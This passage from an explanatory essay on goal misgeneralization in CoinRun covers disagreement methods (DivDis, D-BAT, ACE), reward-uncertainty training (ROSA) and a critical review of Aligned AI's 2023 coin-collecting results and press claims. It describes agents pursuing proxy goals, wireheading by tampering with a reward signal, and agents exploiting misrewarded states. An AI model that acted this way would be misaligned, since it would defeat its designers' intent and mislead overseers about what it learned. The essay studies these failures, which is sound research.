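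Readings are easier to compare than policies. A program can check whether two readings differ by applying both to a single picture of the character at the wall with the coin behind it. It does not need to play the level, so hopping and the choice of route do not affect the result. Once the designer has picked a reading, she can train a policy to maximise it.

In 2020, SMERL trained several policies and chose one of them. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to the best of their knowledge, no earlier work had applied diversification to reinforcement learning. They define diversification as training several models and then choosing the most appropriate one, so their remark is wrong if taken literally. Braun and colleagues trace the search for varied, successful behaviours back further, to evolutionary methods from 2011.

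The remark is more plausible in context. Armstrong and colleagues give two examples, both methods for training varied predictors, and one of them is the disagreement method DivDis. ACE uses disagreement to propose two reward functions. SMERL and the methods that Braun and colleagues describe instead vary the behaviour and take the reward as given.

*Diversify & Conquer* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) appeared a month later and came close. Cho, Lee and Kim gave an agent a few examples of successful outcomes and no other reward. They trained several classifiers to tell those examples from the states the agent had already visited, and to disagree about states drawn from anywhere in the environment. The agent had probably not yet explored the states where the classifiers disagreed, so the algorithm set it practice goals there. This is DivDis-style training inside reinforcement learning, but they averaged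 the classifiers' outputs to guide exploration rather than treating each classifier as a separate hypothesis about what the designer wanted.

### Reward uncertainty in 2026

A more recent method starts from several readings and derives varied behaviour from them. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that variety is a rational response to not knowing the reward. They replace the single reward function with a probability distribution $\rho$ over reward functions. The policy $\pi$ then makes $n$ independent attempts $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ at the same problem, and each reward function counts only the best of them:

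$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{Y_1, \dots, Y_n \sim \pi} \Big[ \max_i R(Y_i) \Big]$$

The approach is called ROSA, for "randomized objectives, set actions". It produces variety because only the best attempt counts for each reward function. If the average attempt counted instead, the policy would do best by maximising the average reward, which a single action could always achieve.

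A simplified CoinRun choice shows the effect. The coin is behind the agent, which can either turn back or carry on to the wall. Give "get the coin" probability $w$ and "go right" probability $1-w$, and let the policy turn back with probability $p$. With two attempts, "get the coin" is satisfied unless both carry on, and "go right" is satisfied unless both turn back:

$$J = w\big(1-(1-p)^2\big) + (1-w)\big(1-p^2\big)$$

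This is largest when $p = w$, so a designer who thinks the two goals are equally likely gets an agent that turns back half the time.

When the coin is at the wall, continuing to the wall satisfies both reward functions, so the best policy always does that and shows no variety. The paper's theorems assume that each reward function has its own best action, which is not the case in fixed-coin levels. Even a learner that already had both reward functions would need levels with a moved coin before ROSA produced two behaviours.

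GX-Chen and colleagues tested ROSA on toy problems and language models. In one toy problem, a small network wrote sequences of whole numbers. One reward function favoured numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other favoured the opposite parity. With ordinary training the network learned nothing because the two rewards cancelled out, but with ROSA it learned to produce both kinds of answer. In another test, eight automatic judges marked a language model's answers to mathematics problems, and six, three or one of the judges had the correct solution, depending on the run. ROSA handled the unreliable judges better than ordinary training did, and better than methods that made the combined reward more pessimistic.

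ROSA's theory and tests cover single-step problems, whereas a CoinRun episode takes many steps. An agent that chose again between the coin and the wall at every step would switch back and forth, which SMERL avoids by keeping the same label for a whole episode. The larger limitation is that ROSA needs someone to supply the reward functions. To write one for "go right", a CoinRun designer with only fixed-coin levels would have to recognise that possible goal herself, and she would then already know to move the coin.

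## How can a learner be trained to hold two readings of the same reward?

A *disagreement method* trains several predictors to give the same answers on labelled data and different answers on unlabelled data. In CoinRun, the predictors would be reward functions instead of policies. One might learn to recognise pictures of the character at the coin, and another might learn to recognise pictures of the character at the right-hand end. Both would account for every reward on the fixed-coin levels.

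Two research groups published such methods at about the same time. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, and *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT. ACE, whose loss function appeared in 2025, builds on the same idea.

### Two collections of pictures

Lee and colleagues explain the idea with cows and camels. If every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier based on the animal and one based on the background both score perfectly. A photograph of a cow in the desert distinguishes them, even without a label, because the first predicts "cow" and the second predicts "camel".

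The method therefore needs labelled *source data*, in which the two features always appear together, and unlabelled *target data*, in which one sometimes appears without the other. In CoinRun, the source data would be frames (single pictures) from fixed-coin levels, each labelled 1 if it came with a reward and 0 if it did not. The target data would be frames from random-coin levels without their rewards. A later test on random-coin levels would not be zero-shot, since the learner would already have seen coins in unusual places.

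The target data also make the search manageable. Infinitely many functions fit the source data, but Lee and colleagues compare them only by their outputs on the target data, so two functions with the same outputs there count as one.

Most of these methods use one neural network with several *heads*. The body of the network turns a picture into a list of features, and each head is a small final layer that turns those features into a probability. Two heads that share a body can still produce different probabilities for the same picture, because each can rely on different features.

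### DivDis: answers that are independent

DivDis minimises a sum of three losses, where $f_i$ is head $i$ and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the designer's choice:

$$\sum_i C(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i S(f_i)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) on the source data. It is small when a head gives high probability to the correct labels. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_j$ on the target data:

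$$I(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i)\, p(\hat{y}_j)\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the actual frequencies of the answer pairs are from those that independent heads would produce. DivDis minimises the mutual information between heads, which is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. SMERL, by contrast, maximises the mutual information between a policy's label and its path.

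A head could also reduce the measured dependence to zero by predicting "no reward" for every new frame, since a constant prediction is independent of everything. The third term discourages this by keeping each head's share of "reward" predictions close to the share the designer expects.

Lee and colleagues chose independence between heads over outright opposition because a head that reverses another head's answers on the target data disagrees with it completely but still relies on exactly the same features. If the first head classifies by background, for example, the second would also classify by background, with the labels swapped.

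The first test of DivDis used points in a plane. The labelled points lay in two diagonally opposite quadrants, so either a vertical or a horizontal line could separate the two classes. The unlabelled points covered all four quadrants. The two heads began with similar functions but diverged until one classified points by horizontal position and the other by vertical position.

DivDis also worked on photographs. In one test, all the labelled pictures showed waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. Each classifier's score was its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Ordinary training scored 7.0%, two networks trained independently scored 34.8%, and DivDis scored 82.4%. As in the mazes, training the predictors to differ worked much better than only changing the random seed.

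But two heads can learn only two readings. Lee and colleagues also tested pictures made of four smaller images, each of which predicted the label. Using four heads instead of two raised accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%. On photographs of objects, the hardest of the four image types, the best of the four heads reached only 53.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding heads therefore does not guarantee that one of them will learn the intended reading.

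### Choosing a head with a few labels

To choose between the heads once they differ, Lee and colleagues rank the target examples by how far apart the heads' answers are, ask a person to label the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. In CoinRun, the top example might be a frame with the character at the wall and the coin behind it. The label "no reward" would rule out the "go right" head.

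Labeling random examples also works for choosing a head, but it wastes labels on pictures that the heads agree about. A person can sometimes choose a head without any new labels by looking at a map of the pixels that each one relies on. In a test pairing handwritten digits with photographs of vehicles, a single well-chosen label identified the better head. On the bird pictures and a set of celebrity portraits, DivDis with 4 target labels beat two methods that retrained a classifier with 128 labels.

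A softer alternative to picking one head is to weight them all. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams et al., 2024) gives head $k$ a weight proportional to $e^{-L_k}$, where $L_k$ can be the number of mistakes the head makes on the new labels. If two CoinRun heads disagree on one labelled frame, the correct head's weight rises from 50% to 73%. After five such frames, it is above 99%.

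The HyRe method works on reward models, which score a language model's answers. Shifting the weights towards harmlessness raised an ensemble's accuracy on harmlessness comparisons from 50.9% to 57.7%, but lowered it on helpfulness comparisons from 66.3% to 64.2%. HyRe has no disagreement loss. Its heads differ mainly because the program adds a different fixed random network to each, and according to the paper they may still collapse into a single function. That would be a serious risk in CoinRun, where repeated training keeps producing the same proxy.

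### D-BAT: disagreement on every example

D-BAT trains separate networks one after another, because Pagliardini and colleagues found it unstable to train both at once. The first network, $h_1$, learns from the source data in the ordinary way. The second, $h_2$, must fit the same labels while minimising an agreement penalty on every target example $\tilde{x}$:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\tilde{x}}(h_1, h_2) = -\log\Big(p^{(0)}_{h_1,\tilde{x}}\, p^{(1)}_{h_2,\tilde{x}} + p^{(1)}_{h_1,\tilde{x}}\, p^{(0)}_{h_2,\tilde{x}}\Big)$$

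Here $p^{(1)}_{h,\tilde{x}}$ is the probability that network $h$ assigns to label 1. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks give opposite answers, so the penalty is zero only if they are certain to disagree. A weight $\alpha$ balances the penalty against the classification loss.

Pagliardini and colleagues base D-BAT on worst-case reasoning. The correct labels for the target data are unknown, so they look for the function that fits the source data and differs most from $h_1$. They prove, for a simple case with two binary features, that if $h_1$ relies on one feature, the best $h_2$ relies only on the other. The proof requires unlabelled examples in which one feature is present without the other.

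In one experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit always matched its label during training but was random during testing. A network trained the ordinary way scored 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the better of two D-BAT networks scored 90.2%.

Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure". They use the same example of points in a plane but draw the unlabelled points only from the two quadrants that have no labelled points. The vertical and horizontal classifiers always give opposite answers there, so their mutual information is at its maximum, and DivDis would reject them even though they are the desired pair.

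The objection is correct for those points. But Lee and colleagues used data covering all four quadrants, on which the same two classifiers disagree half the time and have zero mutual information. The two papers make different assumptions about how often the intended readings will disagree.

### The mix rate

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, give this quantity a name. The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled examples on which the candidate concepts give different answers. For two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$ it is

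$$r = \Pr\big(C_1(x) \neq C_2(x)\big) = r_{(1,0)} + r_{(0,1)}$$

where $r_{(1,0)}$ is the share of examples that fit only the first concept and $r_{(0,1)}$ the share that fit only the second. (The "mix ratio" in the DivDis paper is something else, a property of the labelled data.)

DivDis assumes that the two concepts are independent, which gives a mix rate of 0.5 if each is true of half the examples. D-BAT assumes a mix rate of 1. When a method's assumption is wrong, its loss penalises the two correct concepts for agreeing too often or too rarely.

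### ACE: disagreement on the likeliest examples

The ACE loss trains the heads to disagree on only some of the target examples. The designer supplies a lower bound on the mix rate, and this bound sets the share.

Daniels and colleagues sort disagreements into two *disagreement groups*, (1,0) and (0,1), according to which head answers "yes". Let $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ be the probabilities that the two heads give to "yes". Each training step then works as follows:

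1. The program draws $N$ target examples. It scores each one by $p_1(1-p_2)$ for the group (1,0) and by $(1-p_1)p_2$ for the group (0,1). Each score is the probability that the heads give to that pair of answers.
2. For each group $g$ with lower bound $\bar{r}_g$, it computes $k_g = \lfloor N \bar{r}_g \rfloor$, rounding down, and selects the set $T_g$ of the $k_g$ examples with the highest scores.
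3. It gives the selected examples *pseudo-labels*, which are the learner's own guesses used as if they were true labels. They are *hardened*, meaning exactly 0 or 1. An example in $T_{(1,0)}$ gets the label 1 for the first head and 0 for the second.

In the simplified form that Daniels and colleagues use for a proof, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{x \in T_{(1,0)}} \log\big[p_1(x)(1-p_2(x))\big] + \sum_{x \in T_{(0,1)}} \log\big[(1-p_1(x))\,p_2(x)\big]\Big)$$

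Training adds a weighted version of this term to each head's classification loss on the source data. Because the pseudo-labels are hard, training keeps pushing the heads apart on a selected example until they confidently disagree about it.

Early in training the heads are nearly alike, so their scores are a poor guide to where the concepts differ. The lower bound starts at zero and rises in equal steps with each pass through the data, so the first few pseudo-labels can establish a difference between the heads before the bound rises further.

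A designer can also build what she knows into the loss. In one of the paper's tests, measurements can be tampered with, but never when the true outcome is good. The two readings can then disagree in only one way, so Daniels and colleagues dropped the other kind of disagreement from the loss.

Training also needs a rule for choosing settings and deciding when to stop. Daniels and colleagues use the *total validation loss*, which adds the classification loss on held-out source data to the ACE loss on held-out target data. Accuracy on the source data alone cannot show whether the heads have separated, because two heads that both learned the proxy would score perfectly. The total validation loss requires no target labels, and in their tests it tracked ACE's true accuracy almost perfectly.

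The validation loss can also help set the lower bound. The designer trains with several bounds and picks the highest one that does not make the validation loss much worse. A sharp rise suggests that the loss now requires disagreements that the data do not contain. Daniels and colleagues admit that their cutoff for "much worse" was ad hoc, and they chose it knowing the true mix rates.

### Ten frames from CoinRun

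Suppose the target data are ten frames from random-coin levels, and "get the coin" and "reach the end" imply different rewards in four of them. Partway through training, head A has partly learned to predict reward from getting the coin, and head B from reaching the end. The last two columns show each head's predicted probability of reward.

| Frame | What it shows | Get the coin | Reach the end | Head A | Head B |
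|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes a coin in mid-level | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Takes a coin on a ledge | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | At the end, coin far behind | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | At the end, coin on a ledge above | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | Takes a coin at the end | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 6, 7 | Takes a coin at the end | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 8, 9 | Runs through open ground | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
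| 10 | Runs towards a coin it has not reached | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The true mix rate is 0.4, with 0.2 in each group.

**DivDis** uses only totals across the frames. Each goal is true of five frames, so if the two were independent, both would hold in 2.5 frames on average. Both actually hold in three, which gives the correct answers a mutual information of about 0.03 bits. Head B can bring this to zero by wrongly answering "no" on frame 5, or by moving to 50% on both frame 5 and frame 8. The loss therefore slightly favours about one false disagreement.

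**D-BAT** penalizes agreement between the heads on all ten frames. With the probabilities in the table, about 81% of the penalty comes from frames 5 to 10, where the two goals agree. If head B is the first network and has learned "reach the end", the penalty is smallest when head A always gives the opposite answer. Head A would then be right on frames 1 to 4, but it would give no reward for a coin at the end and would give one for running through open ground.

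**ACE**'s result depends on the lower bound set for each group. With a bound of 0.2, $k_g$ is 2. The highest scores for (1,0) are 0.49 and 0.42, on frames 1 and 2, and the highest for (0,1) are 0.56 and 0.54, on frames 4 and 3. The loss therefore pushes the heads to disagree on exactly the four frames where the goals differ. If the designer sets the bound at 0.3, ACE needs a third frame for each group, and it wrongly picks frame 10 for (1,0) and frame 5 for (0,1).

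| Loss | Frames it pushes apart | False disagreements it forces |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | None in particular | About 1 |
| D-BAT | All ten | 6 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 per group | 1 and 4 | 0 |
| ACE, bound 0.2 per group | 1 to 4 | 0 |
| ACE, bound 0.3 per group | 1 to 5, and 10 | 2 |

A bound that is too low leaves some useful frames out, but it doesn't penalise the heads for disagreeing on them.

Training on the source data helps correct some of these errors. Frame 5 looks just like a rewarded frame from a fixed-coin level, so the classification loss pushes head A back towards the right answer. Frame 10 has no close match in the source data, because no coin there ever appeared away from the end, so a false answer is more likely to remain. Pagliardini and colleagues limit the push to disagree by choosing a small $\alpha$, which ranged from one millionth to 1 in their experiments. They note that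 too strong a push can make the second network give wrong answers only because they differ from the first network's.

### From classifier to reward function

A head that recognises rewarding frames can supply the agent's reward. The designer labels frames from fixed-coin levels with the rewards that the game gave, collects unlabelled frames from random-coin levels, trains two heads on these frames and picks one. The agent then plays random-coin levels, and at each step it receives the chosen head's output on the new frame as its reward. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO can train the agent on this reward.

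If nobody is available to choose between the two heads, the agent can train on their average. The heads could also supply the reward functions that someone would otherwise have to give ROSA. The choice between these methods matters if the designer trusts one reading more than another. In a small test by GX-Chen and colleagues with several reward functions of unequal weight, ordinary training with little randomness settled on the one with the highest weight.

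In games, unlike in collections of photographs, the mix rate depends on how the exploring agent behaves. An agent that reaches the wall after 200 steps and stays there until the 1,000-step limit produces 800 frames "at the end without the coin". An agent that takes a coin in mid-level ends the episode and produces only one frame of the opposite kind. If ACE uses the same lower bound for both groups, it could easily run out of true examples for one of them.

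The proxy reward defined earlier is given once, when the character first reaches the end, but a head that scores single frames would give reward at every step the character spends there. An agent trained on the average of the two heads might then get more reward by waiting at the wall than by fetching the coin. The program could prevent this by giving each head's reward only once per episode.

An agent also seeks out whatever its reward function rewards, including states it rewards by mistake. A classifier that wrongly accepts one frame in a thousand scores very well, but if that frame shows the character standing at the start of a level, an agent trained with the classifier as its reward may stay there indefinitely.

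Unlabelled frames are also harder to obtain than the unlabelled states that Cho and colleagues used. A program could sample those states at random within known limits, but random pixels do not make a CoinRun level, so an agent or a level generator has to supply the frames.

In 2025, Daniels and colleagues tested ACE with two heads on a toy problem and on image and text classifiers, including language models that had to detect tampered measurements, but they did not train a game-playing agent. Aligned AI had used the name ACE for its CoinRun agent in 2023, when Armstrong and colleagues called the algorithm "proprietary" and did not give its loss function. The company had also withheld the details of its 2022 image classifier. When a reader of a post by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman asked how it worked, the reply was that a forthcoming paper would explain. Armstrong, Maranhão and Gorman worked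 on both the 2023 and the 2025 paper, so the methods are probably related, but no published source confirms that the CoinRun agent used the 2025 loss.

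## What did the concept-extrapolation agent do in CoinRun?

In 2023 Aligned AI, a start-up founded in Oxford by Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, announced that its ACE agent had learned to go for the coin on random-coin levels without receiving any reward there. The agent formed two candidate rewards from its training, a person picked one, and the agent then practised with that reward. It got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for an agent trained in the ordinary way.

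### From splintering concepts to smiling faces

Armstrong had been working on the underlying problem since 2020, when he named it *model splintering*. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2022), he explained that a model splinters when the features or concepts on which someone built a goal break down. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the goal to situations where those features or concepts no longer hold.

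His examples came mostly from physics. The concept of energy changed with relativity, but the new concept clearly continues the old one. Temperature has at least two successors, the quantity that physicists define through energy and entropy and the feeling of heat that neuroscientists study. An old concept can therefore have more than one reasonable successor, and the old uses of the word don't determine which one a speaker wants. Other cases are easy, such as a car painted a new colour, which is still a car.

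Armstrong had also tried to state the idea mathematically. In his formalism, a model consists of features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and a probability distribution over their values. A newer model might describe the same gas as atoms bouncing around. One can translate between the two descriptions and compare the probabilities. If they match exactly, the new model only refines the old one. If they differ, the old model contained errors, and anything built on it may need revising. Armstrong told Filan that this formalism might be too general, since he could easily construct toy cases where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. He had come to think that experiments were a better way to learn how hard extrapolation is in practice.

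Aligned AI began those experiments with pictures. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old story about a neural network that was meant to detect tanks but learned to detect the weather. They trained a classifier on photographs of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. It separated the training pictures perfectly but failed on new pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. The company's algorithm then used the new pictures, without labels, to find a second classifier that did recognise tanks.

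To show what the two classifiers had learned, Leask and colleagues picked the pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most strongly. The two most extreme pictures were enough for a person to see which classifier detected tanks. The CoinRun agent later queried a person in much the same way.

In 2022 the company also published a benchmark of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face carried the word "HAPPY" and every unsmiling one the word "SAD". In some of the unlabelled pictures, the face and the word conflicted. A method had to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the text. If both classifiers read the text, they would score 100% on the text and 50% on the expression, so only an average above 75% showed that a method had begun to separate the two. The benchmark was designed to reward methods that needed few conflicting pictures.

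Armstrong described these pictures to Filan as a toy model of *wireheading*, in which a system gets its reward by tampering with the signal instead of achieving what the signal stands for. An AI that had learned to read the word could satisfy its goal by writing "happy" on a picture of an unhappy person.

Armstrong also used the work on pictures to explain how an algorithm can know that there are two features to separate. In his example, each labelled picture shows one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts the label, so a classifier could use hundreds of features. The useful split depends on the unlabelled pictures. It is between top and bottom if they contain a zero above a one, but a different split becomes useful if they contain digits whose left and right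 halves have been swapped.

The random-coin levels in CoinRun serve the same purpose as those unlabelled pictures. They separate the coin from the right-hand end of the level but not from its own colour or outline, so an agent that pursued the coin, its colour or its outline would behave the same way on them. Armstrong told Filan in September 2022 that the company was trying to extend its methods to reinforcement learning, and its CoinRun work was the published result.

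### From fixed coins to a chosen reward

Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent for comparison, on as many fixed-coin levels and for as many steps as Langosco and colleagues had used. The ACE agent also started on fixed-coin levels, where it collected examples of situations that had and had not brought a reward.

Each example contained the two most recent frames, with a bar across the top whose shade of grey encoded the agent's action. The examples used two frames because the character has momentum, and a single frame does not show whether a character in mid-air is rising or falling.

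The agent then explored 50 random-coin levels, moving mainly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. This was at most 2,500 steps of play, compared with 200 million in training. Even a very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, so most of these recordings would have stopped before the character reached the right-hand end. They could show coins in unusual places near the start of a level, but probably few arrivals at an end wall with no coin. Armstrong and colleagues do not report how many of the 50 recordings included a coin.

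ACE compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded examples from the fixed-coin levels. It then produced two reward functions, one corresponding to going right and the other to getting the coin. Aligned AI kept the method for producing them proprietary.

A person then had to choose between the two reward functions. For each function, the agent could show an image that the function scored highly, and the person would say which image showed the right kind of success. The answer provides one bit of information, but it selects a reward function that the agent can apply to every later frame.

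The agent then trained on random-coin levels for another 100,000 steps, using the chosen function instead of the game's reward. The standard agent trained for 2,000 times as many steps as this second round. The round would cover 100 levels if every episode ran to the 1,000-step limit, or perhaps several hundred if the agent usually finished sooner.

That is very little time to learn a platform game, so the agent presumably already had most of the skills it needed. If its improvement came from a new goal, this would be an example of the "little extra training" in Shah and colleagues' provisional test for goal misgeneralization.

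### The four coin rates

Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 other levels with the coin in a random place. Their baseline was a program that learned nothing and randomly chose to move right, jump right, or press right and down together. Even this program collected the coin in more than half the levels.

| Agent | What it learned from | Coin rate | Points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
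| Right-moving baseline | Nothing | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | Rewards on fixed-coin levels | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| "Prudent" ACE agent | The same, then random-coin levels without rewards, using the average of its two candidate rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with the human choice | The same, but using the reward that a person chose | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a "more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent". The comparison is between the two agents' margins over the baseline:

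$$\frac{71.70 - 55.50}{59.13 - 55.50} = \frac{16.20}{3.63} \approx 4.46$$

For the prudent agent the same calculation gives 9.92 / 3.63, or about 2.7, which they describe as more than two-fold.

The ACE agent collected about 21% more coins than the standard agent, not four times as many, as the ratio might suggest. On 50,000 levels, its rate of 71.70% is 35,850 coins, and the standard agent's rate of 59.13% is 29,565. The ACE agent still failed to get the coin in 14,150 levels. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the standard agent's 3.63 points could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava better and not getting stuck.

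They also note that the standard agent's score is quite different from the score Langosco and colleagues reported. A member of that team confirmed to them that the earlier study had used a different baseline, and agreed that their scoring method was reasonable.

With a human choosing which goal was right, the ACE agent beat the standard agent by 12.57 points. The prudent agent, which had no human help, beat the standard agent by 6.29 points, about half as much. The human choice added the other 6.28 points.

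### Why averaging the rewards gets fewer coins

When the coin is away from the wall, the best plan for an agent that maximises the average of the two rewards depends on how risky the level is, and does not always include taking the coin.

Suppose the agent is next to a coin in the middle of a level, and each candidate pays 1 once, as in the definitions of $R$ and $R'$ given earlier. Taking the coin ends the episode and earns an average of ½. The agent could instead jump over the coin, run to the wall and come back. If it reaches the wall with probability $p$, and from there gets back to the coin with probability $q$, this plan earns

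$$p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}q\right)$$

If delayed rewards aren't discounted, running past the coin is the better plan whenever $p(1+q) > 1$. With a 90% chance of reaching the wall, a 20% chance of getting back is enough, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. But the agent would then get the coin only 18% of the time, even though it could have simply taken it.

This calculation does not reproduce the experiment, because the learned rewards were scores for images, which need not equal 1 or be given only once. It does show that a prudent agent can miss coins even if both its candidate rewards are correct and it plays perfectly. An agent with only the coin reward has no reason to take that gamble. We would expect a compromise between two goals to lower the prudent agent's coin rate, so the lower rate may not reflect any failure to learn what a coin looks like.

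### Two filmed levels

Armstrong and colleagues also compared how the agents behaved on individual levels, because a coin rate is an average over thousands of levels and cannot show what an agent was heading for in any one of them. The company released videos of two of those levels.

In a short level, both agents jumped over the coin and went right. The standard agent then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind it. The ACE agent turned back and took the coin. Turning back is hard to explain if the agent's only goal was to go right, but an agent trying both to go right and to get the coin might also do it.

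In the other level, the coin was on an edge with monsters behind it. The standard agent stayed on the left, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' goals. The monsters are in the way of an agent going to the right-hand end, but they hardly matter to one going for the coin, because the level ends before they can get near. The researchers describe the standard agent as "too afraid" to approach the monsters, and apologise in a footnote for the anthropomorphism.

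On this second level, the proxy goal made the standard agent look less skilful. Someone who saw only that agent, stuck on the left, might conclude that it could not handle monsters. The ACE agent's jump suggests that an agent with similar training could reach the coin, though the ACE agent had also practised on random-coin levels.

### What Aligned AI and the press said

The title of the 2023 paper describes goal misgeneralization in CoinRun as being solved, and Armstrong and colleagues write in the introduction that the wider problem of generalising goals is "solveable". In the conclusion, they are more cautious about what they have done so far. They call success in one test environment "a good start" and hope the paper is a first step. But they also expect ACE to solve many of the other test problems for goal misgeneralization, and think it could scale to a full solution.

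The paper's abstract states that the agent uses no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of what the game provides, and of the prudent agent. For the agent that scored 71.70%, however, a person supplied one piece of information about the reward, as the body of the paper acknowledges. A footnote adds that agents will "ultimately" be able to make the selection themselves, a step left to later papers.

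When Armstrong announced the result to other AI safety researchers online, he explained the human choice and said it was the difference between the two ACE agents. He added that the company already had methods for choosing the best reward without human feedback, but he put off discussing them. Aligned AI does not appear to have published a CoinRun score for such a method.

The accounts written for a wider public left out the choice. In a press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, Aligned AI described itself as the first to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark. It said that ACE notices that the test levels have changed and "figures out to go for the coin", as a human would.

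In the *Fortune* article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, Kahn (2023) gave rounded scores of 59% and 72% and described a procedure in which the agent works out its objective on its own. The agent forms two hypotheses, tests which one better explains the new data, and repeats this until it finds an objective that fits.

| Account | How the agent comes to pursue the coin | Does a person choose? |
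|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | It forms two candidate rewards and trains on the selected one | Yes, for the 71.70% agent; no, for the prudent agent |
| Aligned AI's press release | It notices the change and works out the goal | Not mentioned |
| Kahn | It tests two hypotheses against the new data until one fits | Not mentioned |

The procedure described in the *Fortune* report could not have determined which goal was intended, because the new frames came without rewards and so fit both goals equally well.

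A program could follow a fixed rule, such as always choosing the newly found hypothesis over the one that ordinary training favours. That rule would pick the coin here, but it would pick the wrong goal in any game where ordinary training had found the right one.

Kahn also wrote that the previous best software got the coin 59% of the time, about 4% better than an agent acting at random. The 59% was the score of the standard agent that Aligned AI had trained for its own comparison. The random agent chose among only three actions, all of which moved it right. An agent choosing among all 15 of the game's actions would presumably have done much worse.

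Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half of the 50 examples, and that the company eventually wanted an agent to find the right objective the first time it meets something unlike its training data. Kahn illustrates why this matters with the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. In his account, its software had learned to recognise crosswalks instead of pedestrians, and she was crossing elsewhere. A car can't collect 50 examples before responding to such a situation. The CoinRun agent had to collect its examples and then practise, so its test was not zero-shot.

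### After the announcement

By September 2023, according to Kahn, Aligned AI had applied for a patent on ACE and had recently raised $730,000 from investors at a valuation of $24 million. Armstrong announced that the algorithm and several demonstrations would soon be available for testing. No public version of the CoinRun agent seems to have followed, so other researchers have no direct way to repeat the experiment.

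The main later publication under the name ACE is the 2025 paper by Daniels and colleagues, which still marks ACE as "patent pending". They mention goal misgeneralization among the problems the work is relevant to, but report no new CoinRun result.

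## Do the CoinRun scores show that the ambiguity was resolved?

The ACE agent got the coin in 71.70% of random-coin levels and the standard agent in 59.13%. That gap is too large to be explained by a lucky draw of test levels, so the two trained agents almost certainly behaved differently. The reason is much less clear, because the coin rate depends on whether the algorithm found both goals, whether someone chose the right one, and whether the final agent could pursue it competently.

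### Finding, choosing and pursuing a goal

The evidence that ACE found two goals is weak. Armstrong and colleagues state that one candidate reward function corresponded to going right and the other to getting the coin, and they print one high-scoring picture for each. A high-scoring picture doesn't show where the function makes mistakes. A function that responded to any small yellow shape, or only to coins near the ground, might score the same picture highly. The researchers don't report how often each function was right, although they could have measured this by labelling thousands of frames automatically, since the game program tracks the coin's position.

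Armstrong told Kahn that ACE can make AI systems more interpretable because their builders can see what objective the software has learned. This is true only to the extent that a few pictures represent the whole function.

The standard agent's network would probably have helped little in finding the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on fixed-coin levels, then trained controllers to decide at each step on random-coin levels whether an expert should take over. A controller given the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller given only the agent's internal features called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, and seemed to be reacting to ledges. The researchers concluded that the agent's internal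 state does not represent the coin at all. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since a controller can fail to use a feature that is present. But the result suggests that ACE had to learn what a coin looks like from the images, which makes a direct test of the coin reward more important.

As for choosing, a person picked the coin reward, apparently one of the researchers, who already knew the answer. Picking at random would have been right half the time. Suppose an agent trained on the go-right reward would have scored the same as the standard agent. Random picking would then give an average coin rate of

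$$\frac{71.70 + 59.13}{2} \approx 65.4$$

The "prudent" agent, which trained on the average of the two rewards, scored 65.42%. On this assumption, it collected no more coins than guessing which reward was intended would have achieved. Averaging might still be the better choice for a cautious designer, because a wrong guess leaves her with an agent that ignores the coin.

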